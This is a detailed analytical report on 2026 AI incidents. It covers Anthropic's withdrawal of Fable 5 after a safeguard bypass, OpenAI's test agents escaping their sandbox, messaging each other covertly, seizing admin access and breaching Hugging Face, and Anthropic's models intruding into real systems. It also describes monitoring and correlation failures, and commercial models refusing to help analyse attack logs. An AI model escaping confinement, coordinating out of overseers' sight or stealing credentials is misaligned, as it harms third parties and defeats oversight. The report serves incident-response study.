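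O'Brien and colleagues wanted companies to prepare for the disruption customers face when they lose access to a model. A company can keep an allowlist of customers, such as emergency services, who retain access when others lose it, and it can arrange for customers to fall back on an older model. Contracts should warn customers that interruptions may happen. None of these measures work for a model whose weights anyone can download, because its developer no longer controls access.

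The framework includes a hypothetical case in which journalists discover that political groups are misusing a model. The company's security team sees the news, escalates it to the chief information security officer, and restores an old hourly request limit for all customers not on its allowlist. The April 2026 incident later had the same weak point, because the warning again came from outside the company. News reports and tips therefore serve as alerts, and someone has to be on call to read them.

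The paper also warned that companies might become less willing to withdraw a model as more customers came to depend on it. It cited two chatbots that their makers withdrew before many people relied on them, Microsoft's Tay after 16 hours and Meta's Galactica after three days. In June 2026 a much more widely used model became unavailable after three days, though its maker didn't choose to withdraw it.

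### The withdrawal of June 2026

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners. They are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time that Friday, Anthropic received a US export-control directive barring all foreign nationals, wherever they were, from using either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), issued the same day, announced that the company was disabling both models for every customer.

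The government had not asked for that. But the order took effect at once, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. It could easily block any single account, but it had never collected the information needed to tell which accounts to block. In an emergency, a company can only make the distinctions it has prepared for. Recording every user's nationality would have drawbacks, though, and few companies would do it just in case a government asked.

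The government issued the directive after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. *Anthropic Suspends Mythos Access Following Government Security Concerns* (PYMNTS, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that conversations involving Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, prompted the government to act. The directive gave no details of the security concern.

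Anthropic disputed the severity, saying that the technique had exposed only minor software flaws and that less capable models could find them too. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every other model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its own small Haiku 4.5. The company had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, but outsiders with access to those models and the Amazon report could check this claim. If the claim is right, the withdrawal removed little that an attacker could not get elsewhere.

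Access returned in stages. On 26 June the government approved access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, though customers who used it through other companies' cloud services waited longer. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had spent the time working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests, as Bove (2026) reported in Fortune.

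Legitimate users lost the public model for 19 days. Anthropic described it as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, so a three-day-old model can have far more users than the early chatbots had. Customers could fall back on the company's other models, but anyone who had built a product around Fable 5 had to change it on a weekend without notice. McCann (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, warned businesses that the new safeguards would prevent a simple return to normal.

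Anthropic had used the interval to train a classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming and passes them to an older model, Opus 4.8. In the terms of the table, the company replaced a full withdrawal with the removal of a capability. This narrower response was less disruptive but took about two weeks to build. A withdrawal can provide that time when a flaw is dangerous enough, but Anthropic's evidence suggests that this model could have stayed online during the work.

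Part of the trouble was that there was no agreed way to rate the severity of such a finding. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scheme would score each bypass on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. For the most severe class, Anthropic proposes to start deploying countermeasures as soon as it confirms the severity. It is also setting up a team to watch the main channels for such reports around the clock.

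## Four warnings at OpenAI, May to July 2026

Anthropic learned of the April misuse from an outside tip. OpenAI's own staff and monitoring tools detected problems four times, in late May and on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, but the company shut the activity down only after the 19 July alert. By then, models taking a cybersecurity test had left their sandbox and entered other systems, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

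Almost everything known about the four decisions comes from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, studied the models' behaviour independently. But as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) makes clear, OpenAI's response was outside their remit, and they did not see OpenAI's report before it was published. OpenAI also hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate its key findings. Outsiders have had little chance to check OpenAI's account of who knew what, and the report gives the least detail on this subject.

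### A test that looks like an attack

The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran it without the classifiers that screen its public products, to measure the models' full capabilities. The models worked as agents, which carry out a task on their own using tools. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, in a sandbox without unrestricted access to the internet. But many sandboxes shared an internal service, Artifactory, which let agents download software packages. The agents also used it to post messages to each other and to reach the internet.

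Alerts from such a test are hard to triage because the agents are supposed to attack software. As an invented example, suppose a tool raises an alert whenever a program scans the network, and never misses a real escape. If harmless programs in an ordinary office set it off on one day in 1,000, an alert multiplies the odds of an escape by 1,000. If a hacking test sets it off on half of the days without an escape, an alert only doubles the odds. The responder has to find out whether the agents are attacking the right target, and may need to ask the people who run the test. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concluded that OpenAI's monitoring had failed to alert those people.

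OpenAI had monitors that could have told the difference. They read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes as it works, in which agents often stated plainly what they were doing. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), these monitors covered many of its training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not the evaluations in this incident.

DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, a reprint of a New York Times story, describes emails in which two employees warned executives about such a gap months before the intrusion. They wrote that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so the models could be released on time. The employees said no new security measures followed. A spokesperson told the newspaper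 that OpenAI took all such concerns seriously.

### Late May: one team sees the messages

On 12 May, an agent in a training run left a note on the package service asking other agents for a file. Other agents began finding such notes and adding their own, and on 26 May agents used the service to reach the internet. Around that time, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and also saw instances of forbidden internet access.

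OpenAI does not name the team or record any decision the team made. Metz and Stone reported in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that OpenAI had known since late May. Only some of its employees knew then, and forty days later the leaders responsible for incident detection and response still did not know that the message board existed.

The team may have thought it was looking at an ordinary training problem. Models often find unintended ways to earn the training reward for a task, and OpenAI's researchers routinely fix them. On that view, an agent using a forbidden channel is a fault for the researchers to fix, and nobody needs to alert the security staff. OpenAI now accepts that agents' behaviour does not always fit its usual categories of safety and security incidents. If that was the difficulty in May, the team had no severity level for what it saw and no obvious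 person to report it to.

Staff observations also lack the safeguards of a paging system. If a researcher mentions something odd to a colleague who then forgets it, no system alerts the next person.

OpenAI published two accounts on the same day that differ in how much blame it accepts. It wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and in the shorter post that they "should have". The stronger wording seems right for late May, since the team had seen agents break two restrictions, one on internet access and one on communication. These breaches showed that the sandbox was not working, whatever the agents' reasons.

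Other activity that month went unnoticed. In September an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, found evidence that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face user accounts and used them to probe the site as early as 13 May, though apparently without breaking in. *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times, quotes his view that catching this in May could have prevented the larger intrusion in July. OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the 13 May event and had notified Hugging Face of his findings. Preventing the July intrusion would also have required OpenAI to act on what it detected, which is doubtful because the late May sightings led to no recorded action.

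### 27 June: the run continues

On Saturday 27 June, a cybersecurity monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to scanning inside its research network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the package service as a message board and as a way to move through the network. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run.

Detection and routing had worked, and the diagnosis was correct but incomplete. The failure was the decision to let the run continue. OpenAI gives no reasons for it, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the report contains no reasoning by any employee. It is also unclear who decided. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the on-call staff "determined" that the run could go on, but OpenAI's own word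 is "advised", which suggests that someone else may have had the final say. More may come out, since Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI.

The responders seem to have been unaware of at least two problems, the message board and the agents' administrator access to the package service. Agents had obtained that access at 20:15 UTC the evening before and created two administrator accounts of their own within 22 minutes, but OpenAI's responders found evidence of this only on 5 July. METR later obtained the transcript of the agent believed to have got in first, which also mentions the message board. Anyone who had read that transcript on 27 June would have seen both problems, but an on-call responder would first have had to find it among those of many other agents.

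The other missing fact was that agents had been reaching the internet, which the internal team had seen in May. The alert of 27 June concerned activity inside OpenAI's own network, where one might expect a hacking test to produce some scanning. Anyone who combined the two observations would have seen that agents able to move through the internal network might also be able to get out of it, and that agents in separate runs had been leaving messages for a month. OpenAI does not indicate that anyone did so at the time.

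Even without these facts, the case for stopping was strong. Ending a test run wastes some computing time and delays a result. If a real escape would do a thousand times as much harm, it makes sense to stop whenever the chance of one is above one in a thousand, and the chance was surely higher than that when agents were already moving through the network. The responders may have given more weight to the delay from stopping a test on a Saturday if they believed, as the executives had reportedly told the two employees, that tests had to proceed as fast as possible. There is no direct evidence that this influenced them.

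They also presumably had no clear rules in June for which kinds of behaviour required escalation or who could stop a run, because OpenAI began to define these rules only later. Dempsey (2026), in *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure*, advises companies to rehearse for agents that pursue a legitimate goal by unintended means. An on-call team used to human intruders might not treat such an agent as a threat, because nobody sent it to do harm.

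### 5 July: a quick repair and a restart

The agents kept using the package service so heavily that it stopped working late on Saturday 4 July. A monitoring alert went off on Sunday. While restoring the service, responders noticed unusual activity and opened a security incident. This time they found an unauthorised administrator account and other changes showing that agents had taken control of the service. The agents had been in control for nine days.

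OpenAI took the service offline that day, kept its storage as evidence and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt copy was running by 01:16 UTC on 6 July, about five and a half hours after the time OpenAI gives for the incident's opening. Responders removed a credential shared by many sandboxes, blocked the route to administrator access and limited the requests agents could make. They also reported the flaw to JFrog, the software's maker. According to METR, OpenAI paused some evaluations during this work and approved their restart on 7 July.

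By the usual standards of computer security, this was a good response to a compromised server. It did not address why agents in separate runs were working together, because the leaders in charge did not know they were. The rebuild erased the messages from the working system, but OpenAI describes this as a side effect, not a deliberate attempt to close the message board.

OpenAI's post illustrates this lack of knowledge with the team that had seen the messages in May. But the on-call staff had also identified the message board on 27 June, while working on an alert about the same service. Either they did not pass the finding on, or they recorded it somewhere that nobody looked on 5 July, eight days later. OpenAI does not say which. Searching for earlier alerts about the package service would have been an easy first step, but Kersten and colleagues found that analysts often skip it.

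With that knowledge, the leaders could have asked whether agents could still leave messages for one another on the rebuilt service. They could also have asked what the models had learned, since rebuilding a server does not remove habits a model has picked up in training. OpenAI had trained its internal research model, which later did most of the damage at Hugging Face, during the weeks when agents were using the message board and reaching the internet.

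The repair seemed to work at first. Three attempts to reach outside addresses failed on 6 July. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, agents reached the internet again by another route. This was about three hours after the earliest of the new runs that METR examined had started, and less than two days after the rebuilt service came online. A new message board appeared the same day.

### Eleven days without an alert

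OpenAI mentions no alert between 8 July, when the agents regained internet access, and 19 July.

| Event | Date | Days before the alert of 19 July |
|---|---|---|
| Agents reach the internet; an internal team notices around this time | Tuesday 26 May | 54 |
| On-call staff advise against stopping the run | Saturday 27 June | 22 |
| Responders open a security incident | Sunday 5 July | 14 |
| Agents regain internet access | Wednesday 8 July | 11 |
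| Agents first extract confidential data from Hugging Face | Saturday 11 July | 8 |

The agents took about 77 hours to get from the internet to Hugging Face's confidential data (the time to harm), while detection alone took 276 hours. On 9 July, OpenAI's network controls blocked one agent's attempt to reach the internet, but the agent later found a way around them. OpenAI does not mention that the block alerted anyone. An attempt to leave a sandbox that the agent has no legitimate reason to leave is about as clear a signal as a monitor can get, and a control that blocks the attempt without alerting anyone wastes that signal.

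OpenAI believes its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. On 19 July, responders made the first shutdowns five and a half hours after an alert. At that speed, a page on 10 July would have led to the first shutdowns more than 18 hours before the breach.

OpenAI's estimate is probably somewhat optimistic, because researchers tuned their monitors on the behaviour in this incident before searching old transcripts for it. More importantly, the hypothetical page would have helped in July only if the person who received it had acted on it. The alert of 27 June came much earlier, two weeks before the breach of Hugging Face, but the run continued.

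### 19 July: from alert to shutdown

The alert that finally led to a shutdown came at 12:03 UTC on Sunday 19 July, or 5:03 a.m. in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based. The monitoring tool had detected unusual requests about identities and permissions from accounts linked to the package service. Responders later traced the requests to ExploitGym. Hugging Face had already publicly reported a breach, but nobody at OpenAI had yet connected it to the alert.

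The agents carried on while the responders investigated.

| Time (UTC) | Event | Time since the alert |
|---|---|---|
| 12:03 | The monitoring tool raises an alert | 0 |
| 14:43 | Agents use stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets | 2 h 40 min |
| 15:59 | Agents take full control of a machine outside their sandbox | 3 h 56 min |
| 16:48 | An agent creates an administrator account | 4 h 45 min |
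| 17:34 | Agents solve one of the assigned tasks | 5 h 31 min |
| 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the test runs | 5 h 34 min |
| 00:55, 20 July | Responders delete the administrator account | 12 h 52 min |

Responders would have had to cut off access within two hours and 40 minutes to protect the 956 secrets, which included credentials for the monitoring tool's own sensors. OpenAI does not report that the agents used these credentials to interfere with the monitoring. But an intruder who gains control of the sensors may be able to prevent the next alert, so the harm from a slow response can be out of proportion to the delay.

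OpenAI has not published when someone first acknowledged the alert, how long the investigation took or who ordered the shutdown, so outsiders can't tell whether most of the five and a half hours was spent on waiting, triage or deciding. Some of the time must have been spent finding the source, since the alert identified accounts rather than a particular test. The responders also seem to have lacked a quick way to stop every run of one kind. OpenAI is now building a tool that finds and halts evaluations by type, agent or task.

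It is also unclear why the responders stopped the runs this time and not on 27 June, because OpenAI does not compare the two decisions. They were probably more suspicious in July because they knew that agents had taken over the package service two weeks earlier, and because the agents were interfering with the system that controls permissions in OpenAI's cloud, which is harder to mistake for part of a test than scanning is.

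All three alerts from monitoring tools, on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, came on weekends. If alerts came at random, this would happen about one time in 43, but a pattern noticed afterwards in three events is weak evidence. OpenAI has not disclosed how many people were on duty. Responders took a compromised service offline the same day on Sunday 5 July, whereas the observations of late May, when the internet access began on a Tuesday, led to no known response. The dates do not show that weekend staffing affected the outcome. Still, agents work through the weekend, so the people who can stop them have to be reachable then.

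### Ten days of containment

Responders had blocked all new ExploitGym runs by 20 July. In the first hours of that day, they ended six groups of programs that agents had started, removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. They also cut the sandboxes off from outside networks and later removed the sandboxes' package service. These measures were much broader than the repair of 5 July because this time OpenAI assumed that any route it left open might fail.

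The same day, OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible for the breach at Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) made this public on 21 July and later described a review with outside advisers, overseen by its Safety and Security Committee.

Shutting down the models took longer than shutting down the test. By 23 July, staff reported that they had ended all work involving the family of internal research models and locked down the weights. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model that had done most of the damage, and of models derived from it. These dates are hard to reconcile, since a complete shutdown by 23 July should have left no training or use of that model to stop two days later. The earlier shutdown may not have covered training, or staff may have missed something.

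On 29 July, OpenAI found and shut down another checkpoint (a copy of a model saved during training) from the same family. This was ten days after the alert and six days after the report that all work with the family had ended. The checkpoint handled little traffic, which may be why nobody had noticed it. OpenAI does not report that it did any harm.

A responder can end one run knowing only which run it is, but shutting down a family of models requires a list of every saved copy and every place where one is in use. A laboratory that constantly trains and tests new versions may not have such a list. Searching for unusually heavy activity would miss copies that few people use. The list has to exist before the incident, much as Anthropic would have needed to know its users' nationalities before the order of 12 June.

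OpenAI moved the checkpoints to restricted storage and removed the copies that researchers had been using. This was sensible, but it made the investigation harder because METR's investigators could not question the model that had led the intrusion. OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either.

The message board is also slightly weaker evidence because OpenAI copied it on 20 July, the day after agents gained powers that might have let them edit it. METR thinks it unlikely that they changed anything important but could not rule this out. Responders who suspect that an intruder has administrator access should therefore copy the records as early as they can, even before they understand them.

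### Would stopping the run on 27 June have prevented the intrusion?

If the on-call staff had only ended the June run, they probably would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face. The agents that broke in belonged to new runs, which OpenAI launched from 7 July onwards. Ending the June run would have left the administrator accounts and the message board in place for the next agents to find. Something similar happened on 19 July, when agents from a different model, in a separate run, regained administrator access with material that earlier agents had left behind.

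The response of 5 July suggests that a shorter and narrower interruption in June, such as ending a run, would probably not have worked better. In July OpenAI rebuilt the service, revoked credentials, wiped the message board and paused evaluations, but agents were back on the internet within hours of the restart. The new runs used a model that had learned to look for routes to the internet, and the rebuilt service still had some.

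Ending a run during an attack can still limit the damage. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, many of the agents attacking Hugging Face, including those coordinating the others, stopped at the same moment, and activity fell sharply afterwards. METR could not establish why they stopped, but suspects that an outside process ended them. No responder is known to have ordered the stop.

A stop on 27 June could have prevented the intrusion at Hugging Face by giving people a reason and time to investigate. Ten days remained before the July runs began, compared with two after the incident of 5 July. Investigators would have had a good chance of finding the administrator accounts, which were less than a day old, and might have heard from the team that had seen agents on the internet in May. If they had then blocked the test and removed the package service from the sandboxes, as happened on 20 July, the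 intrusion would almost certainly not have happened as it did, because the agents got out through that service.

Several steps in this chain are uncertain. The on-call staff already knew about the message board on 27 June and did not think it serious, so a paused test might have resumed on Monday with only a written note as follow-up. To prevent that, OpenAI would have needed a rule that the test could not resume until someone had explained why agents were exchanging messages and confirmed that they no longer could. The rule would have been just as useful on 5 July, when the runs were already paused, six days before the breach.

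The approval to restart on 7 July therefore mattered at least as much as the advice of 27 June, although it has attracted less attention. OpenAI has not disclosed who approved the restart or what they checked. The researchers then launched tens of thousands of agents. Starting with a few hundred would have been more cautious but might not have exposed the problem, since a single agent started July's main message board. To find that board, someone who knew about the earlier one would have had to look for a replacement.

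## The same intrusion seen from Hugging Face

Hugging Face's monitoring detected OpenAI's agents over the weekend of 11 July, about a week before the alert at OpenAI that led to a shutdown. It picked up enough that weekend to justify paging the on-call team, but Hugging Face's alert did not page them. Hugging Face cut the agents off on Monday 13 July without knowing whose they were.

Hugging Face, the victim of the intrusion, published a short account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on 16 July and a detailed one, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. The IT firm noze noted in its summary, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, that no outside investigator had yet confirmed the detailed account.

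### What the monitoring picked up

At least two layers of monitoring produced signals. Runtime analysis watches programs as they run, and a security information and event management system (SIEM) collects logs from many systems in one place. A language model then triaged the signals to separate real ones from the daily noise. Hugging Face says correlation revealed the intrusion. Correlation means judging alerts together when they concern the same machine, account or period.

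Readers of the longer account disagree about what went wrong next. noze concludes that correlation was missing, so nobody could see the whole attack while it was running. Hatagale, in *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)*, argues that the system combined the signals into a coherent warning but did not raise its severity or page anyone. Hatagale's reading fits better with the disclosure of 16 July and the repair Hugging Face chose. Both may be partly right if the correlation worked but came late. Hugging Face's list of priorities, reproduced in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, includes correlating activity across systems more quickly.

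The delay mattered because the agents needed time to extend their access. According to OpenAI, they went from running commands on one machine to administrator access across several of Hugging Face's clusters (groups of connected machines) in under 13 hours. Responders who took five and a half hours, as OpenAI's did on 19 July, could still have stopped the agents before they gained that access if a page had reached them within about seven hours of the first command.

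noze dates the theft of the credential that gave the agents this access to 22:43 UTC on Saturday. The last recorded action came at 14:14 UTC on Monday, after the security team had cut network access. The agents may therefore have had administrator access for more than a day and a half.

The damage was smaller than that access would have allowed. Hugging Face found that the only customer content the agents reached was a set of test solutions in five datasets. The agents also read records of search queries. The company rebuilt the affected machines, revoked the stolen credentials and began replacing others as a precaution.

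### Seventeen thousand actions

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions. The daily counts are from noze.

| Day | Actions recovered | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 9 July | 3,779 | Leaving OpenAI's sandbox and setting up outside it |
| Friday 10 July | 1,135 | Looking for targets |
| Saturday 11 July | 7,677 | Spreading through Hugging Face's systems |
| Sunday 12 July | 3,892 | Using stolen credentials on the internal network |
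| Monday 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data out and cleaning up |

Saturday's total averages one action every 11 seconds. Prophet Security, which sells security software, estimates in *The Hugging Face Breach* that a person can fully investigate 20 to 30 alerts in a shift. If every action on Saturday had set off one alert, investigating them all would have taken at least 256 shifts. Most of that work would have been wasted, because most of the actions failed. Hatagale counts only 56 actions that took data out, so an analyst who checked 30 of the 17,600 actions at random would have had about a 9% chance of finding any of them.

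These figures overstate what Hugging Face's staff faced that weekend. The company reconstructed the list afterwards, largely from the agents' own logs, which it retrieved from an outside machine the agents had used as a base. Its monitors could not have detected most of what happened on that machine, and the actions on Thursday and Friday came before the break-in.

The list is probably also incomplete. Hugging Face's account describes a single agent, but the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* reports that METR later found about 700 agents had attacked the company over six days. The drop on Sunday also doesn't show that the defenders were already slowing the attack. Many agents stopped suddenly early that morning, but no responder is known to have ordered them to stop.

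### How weak alerts add up to a page

Paging someone for every alert would not have solved the problem. *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that 94.1% of AI-related security alerts were noise. Correlation leaves each alert at low severity and pages someone only for a combination of alerts that is unlikely to be harmless.

Suppose a company has 10,000 machines, and an intruder controls one of them. The company uses three monitoring tools. Each day, each tool has a 60% chance of flagging a compromised machine and a 1% chance of flagging a healthy one. All these figures are invented.

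| When the system pages someone | Chance of catching the intruder | False pages a day | Chance that a page is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one tool flags the machine | 94% | 297 | 0.3% |
| At least two tools flag it | 65% | 3 | 18% |
| All three tools flag it | 22% | 0.01 | 96% |

An alert from one tool is real less than 1% of the time, so it belongs in a queue. If the team is paged only when two tools flag the same machine, nearly one page in five is real, and the team can cope with the three false pages a day. This rule catches slightly more intruders than any single tool, with about 3% as many false alarms. Requiring all three tools to agree almost eliminates false pages but misses most intruders.

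The calculation assumes that the tools are independent, meaning that a false alert from one tool on a healthy machine doesn't make a false alert from another more likely, and that when an intruder controls the machine, whether one tool detects the intruder doesn't affect whether another does. This assumption often fails because one harmless event can set off several tools. Suppose ten healthy machines a day run a legitimate job that triggers all three. The strictest rule then produces ten false pages a day instead of one every hundred days, and the chance that a page is real falls from 96% to 2%.

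Hugging Face is exposed to this problem because its machines process datasets that strangers upload, and some of those datasets must look odd without being malicious. Hatagale suggests replaying the recorded attack against a company's detection rules to see at which action each rule fires and whether it also fires on an ordinary job. This test would reveal dependence between the tools, which a calculation like this one misses, but only for attacks that resemble the recorded one.

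Correlation also depends on how the system groups alerts. The agents worked from many short-lived sandboxes, so grouping alerts by source would have spread the attack across many small groups. Grouping them by the machine under attack would probably have worked better.

A system can correctly link several alerts to one attack and still not page anyone. This can happen if it gives the combined alert the same severity as its parts, so that three low-severity alerts produce another low-severity alert, which waits in a queue. The public accounts do not establish that this happened at Hugging Face.

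### The new paging rule

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that a high-severity signal now pages a responder within minutes, on any day of the week. The last part suggests that weekend cover had been weaker, although the company doesn't say so.

The rule alone would not have changed the outcome on 11 July, because the alert never reached high severity. Hugging Face says it has also improved detection, which may include how its system sets severity. It does not say in the announcement whether a second person is paged if the first does not answer, or whether the responder may disconnect production systems without asking anyone. With 13 hours available, either of these would have mattered far more than sending the page a few minutes sooner or later.

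### When the models refused to help

To find out what the agents had done, Hugging Face first sent its logs to leading commercial models over the internet. Their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. According to noze, the models were Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, and their safeguards did not distinguish analyzing an attack from launching one. The stricter classifier that Anthropic had added to Fable 5 before its return two weeks earlier may have contributed to the blocks.

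Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai whose weights anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines. The company reports that the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. The model also helped identify which credentials the agents had taken, and so which to revoke. A plain search of the logs had found only a quarter of the stolen secrets, because the agents had disguised the rest. Without a model that would decode them, Hugging Face would have had to replace every credential the agents might have touched or risk leaving some stolen ones valid.

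Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026) overstates the case when it concludes that effective defence would have been impossible without the switch. The refusals affected the reconstruction of the attack, which Hugging Face's own triage system had already detected.

One remedy is to exempt verified responders from some safeguards. The argument for this is that an attacker can choose a model without safeguards, so refusals mainly hold back people who follow the rules. There is already a basis for such exemptions, since OpenAI and Anthropic limit their most capable cybersecurity models to approved organisations, as SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack* notes. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, after the incident.

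Attackers could also steal an exemption, and the danger is greatest during an incident. The agents at Hugging Face had taken credentials for its code repositories and its messaging service. If one of the company's ordinary keys had carried an exemption, the agents might have taken that key too and gained access to a powerful model that would help with attacks. Checking a responder's identity during an emergency is also risky, because an attacker can pose as a victim who needs help urgently. A provider could reduce both risks by approving named people in advance, giving them separate keys that work only during a declared incident, and reviewing their requests. Limiting the exemption to analysis would be harder, because a good explanation of an attack is also useful to someone who wants to repeat it.

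Hugging Face advises other companies to test a capable model on their own machines before they need it. It did not ask providers to drop their safeguards. Running the model locally also keeps stolen credentials in the logs inside the company, which no exemption from those safeguards can do. The drawbacks are the cost of the hardware and reliance on a model that may be weaker than the best commercial ones.

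Nvidia drew a broader conclusion, citing the case as a reason to keep powerful open models available to defenders. Nvidia has an interest in the matter because it produced the compressed version of GLM-5.2 that Hugging Face used. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that open access may help attackers more than defenders in some cases, and that rigorous testing before release should determine whether a model raises the risk. Hugging Face's experience supports having some local model ready, but one incident cannot show whether open models help defenders more than attackers overall.

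### Two investigations of one incident

When Hugging Face published its disclosure on Thursday 16 July, it did not know which model the attacker had used. It suspected only that someone had built the agents on a framework for security research. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer that wanted to know whether its own data was affected. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates the contact to 16 July, based on a talk by OpenAI, but OpenAI's later written report gives 17 July.

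The connection emerged on Monday 20 July, a day after OpenAI's alert. The agents had stored files in an account on an outside service, and OpenAI's responders asked Hugging Face to revoke the Hugging Face credentials they had found there. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them after its own break-in, and that its investigation had also turned up the same outside account and the network name of OpenAI's package service. That day, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reported only that an AI agent framework was responsible. OpenAI publicly named its own models on 21 July.

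By then the attacker had gone unidentified for about a week, according to a Reuters report cited in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI agent goes rogue and hacks popular AI community*. The delay did further harm because the agents were still active inside OpenAI. If the companies had made the connection on 17 July, OpenAI would have had two days to stop the agents before they read 956 of its stored secrets.

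It is not publicly known whether Hugging Face had already found OpenAI's network name when OpenAI got in touch on 17 July. If it had, a conversation between the two security teams might have settled the matter that day. OpenAI's enquiry, made as a customer asking about its own data, may never have reached the investigators. Even if it did, it gave them little reason to compare evidence.

Matching credentials eventually revealed the link, and companies could check for such matches routinely. Hugging Face could have published a hash of each stolen key, a code calculated from the key that lets others recognise the key but not reconstruct it. The 16 July disclosure included nothing like this for other companies to search for. The agents had shared Hugging Face credentials on OpenAI's package service, so a search there would probably have found a match. Publishing the hashes would show an attacker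 which thefts the victim had noticed, but once the victim has revoked the keys, the attacker can learn this by trying them.

A shared list of on-call security contacts at AI companies would also have helped. Hugging Face gave the public an address for reports, but it needed a way to ask the companies that test such agents whether the agents were theirs. The agents had sought the solutions to particular hacking tests, so a message naming those tests would have narrowed the search to the few organisations likely to be running them. A victim may hesitate to tell competitors about an unfinished investigation, especially when one of them may be responsible. The person who answers must also be able to find out what their company's agents are doing. A list of current tests with their network names and outside accounts would have let OpenAI's on-call responder check within minutes.

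## Intrusions that set off no alarm: Anthropic's evaluations, April to July 2026

Hugging Face's monitoring detected an intruder within a couple of days. Anthropic received no alert when its models broke into the systems of outside organisations during cybersecurity tests, and found the intrusions months later by searching its own records.

In the tests, a model was asked to attack a fictional company and told that it had no internet access. Irregular, a security firm that builds such tests for AI companies, supplied the environment, which was in fact open to the internet. In a few runs, the model looked for its target outside the test and got into real systems.

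| Model | Runs | Effect outside the test | Found in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Copied user data from one company's live database and deleted records | July |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems, then entered a security firm's database | July |
| Internal research model | 1 | Broke into one company's application, then stopped | July |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Took control of an outsider's system and read one person's details | August |

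### How the intrusions came to light

After OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic decided to check its own tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the review began on 23 July. That day, staff found transcripts (records of what a model did and wrote during a run) in which Claude might have been on the internet, and the company stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations. By 24 July it had identified three incidents among 141,006 runs. It notified Irregular and the affected organisations, except one it could not reach, on 27 July and published its account on 30 July.

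Anthropic published quickly, a week after its first search, but the earliest of the three incidents dated from April. Casar complained that nothing in Anthropic's answers to Congress suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents, and the published evidence supports him. Anthropic calls the review proactive, which is fair in that no victim had complained, but a competitor's disclosure prompted it.

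The first search also missed a set of transcripts. It relied on AI agents to find the relevant ones, and they overlooked a set that Anthropic found in August while collecting records for METR. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, added a fourth incident, which had happened in January and gone unnoticed for about seven months. A week before publication, Casar had asked whether the company could now affirm that the first three incidents were the only ones.

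Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. An automatic scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This is somewhat reassuring, but a search that finds four known cases could still miss many unknown ones. In October the company reported milder cases, some involving government websites.

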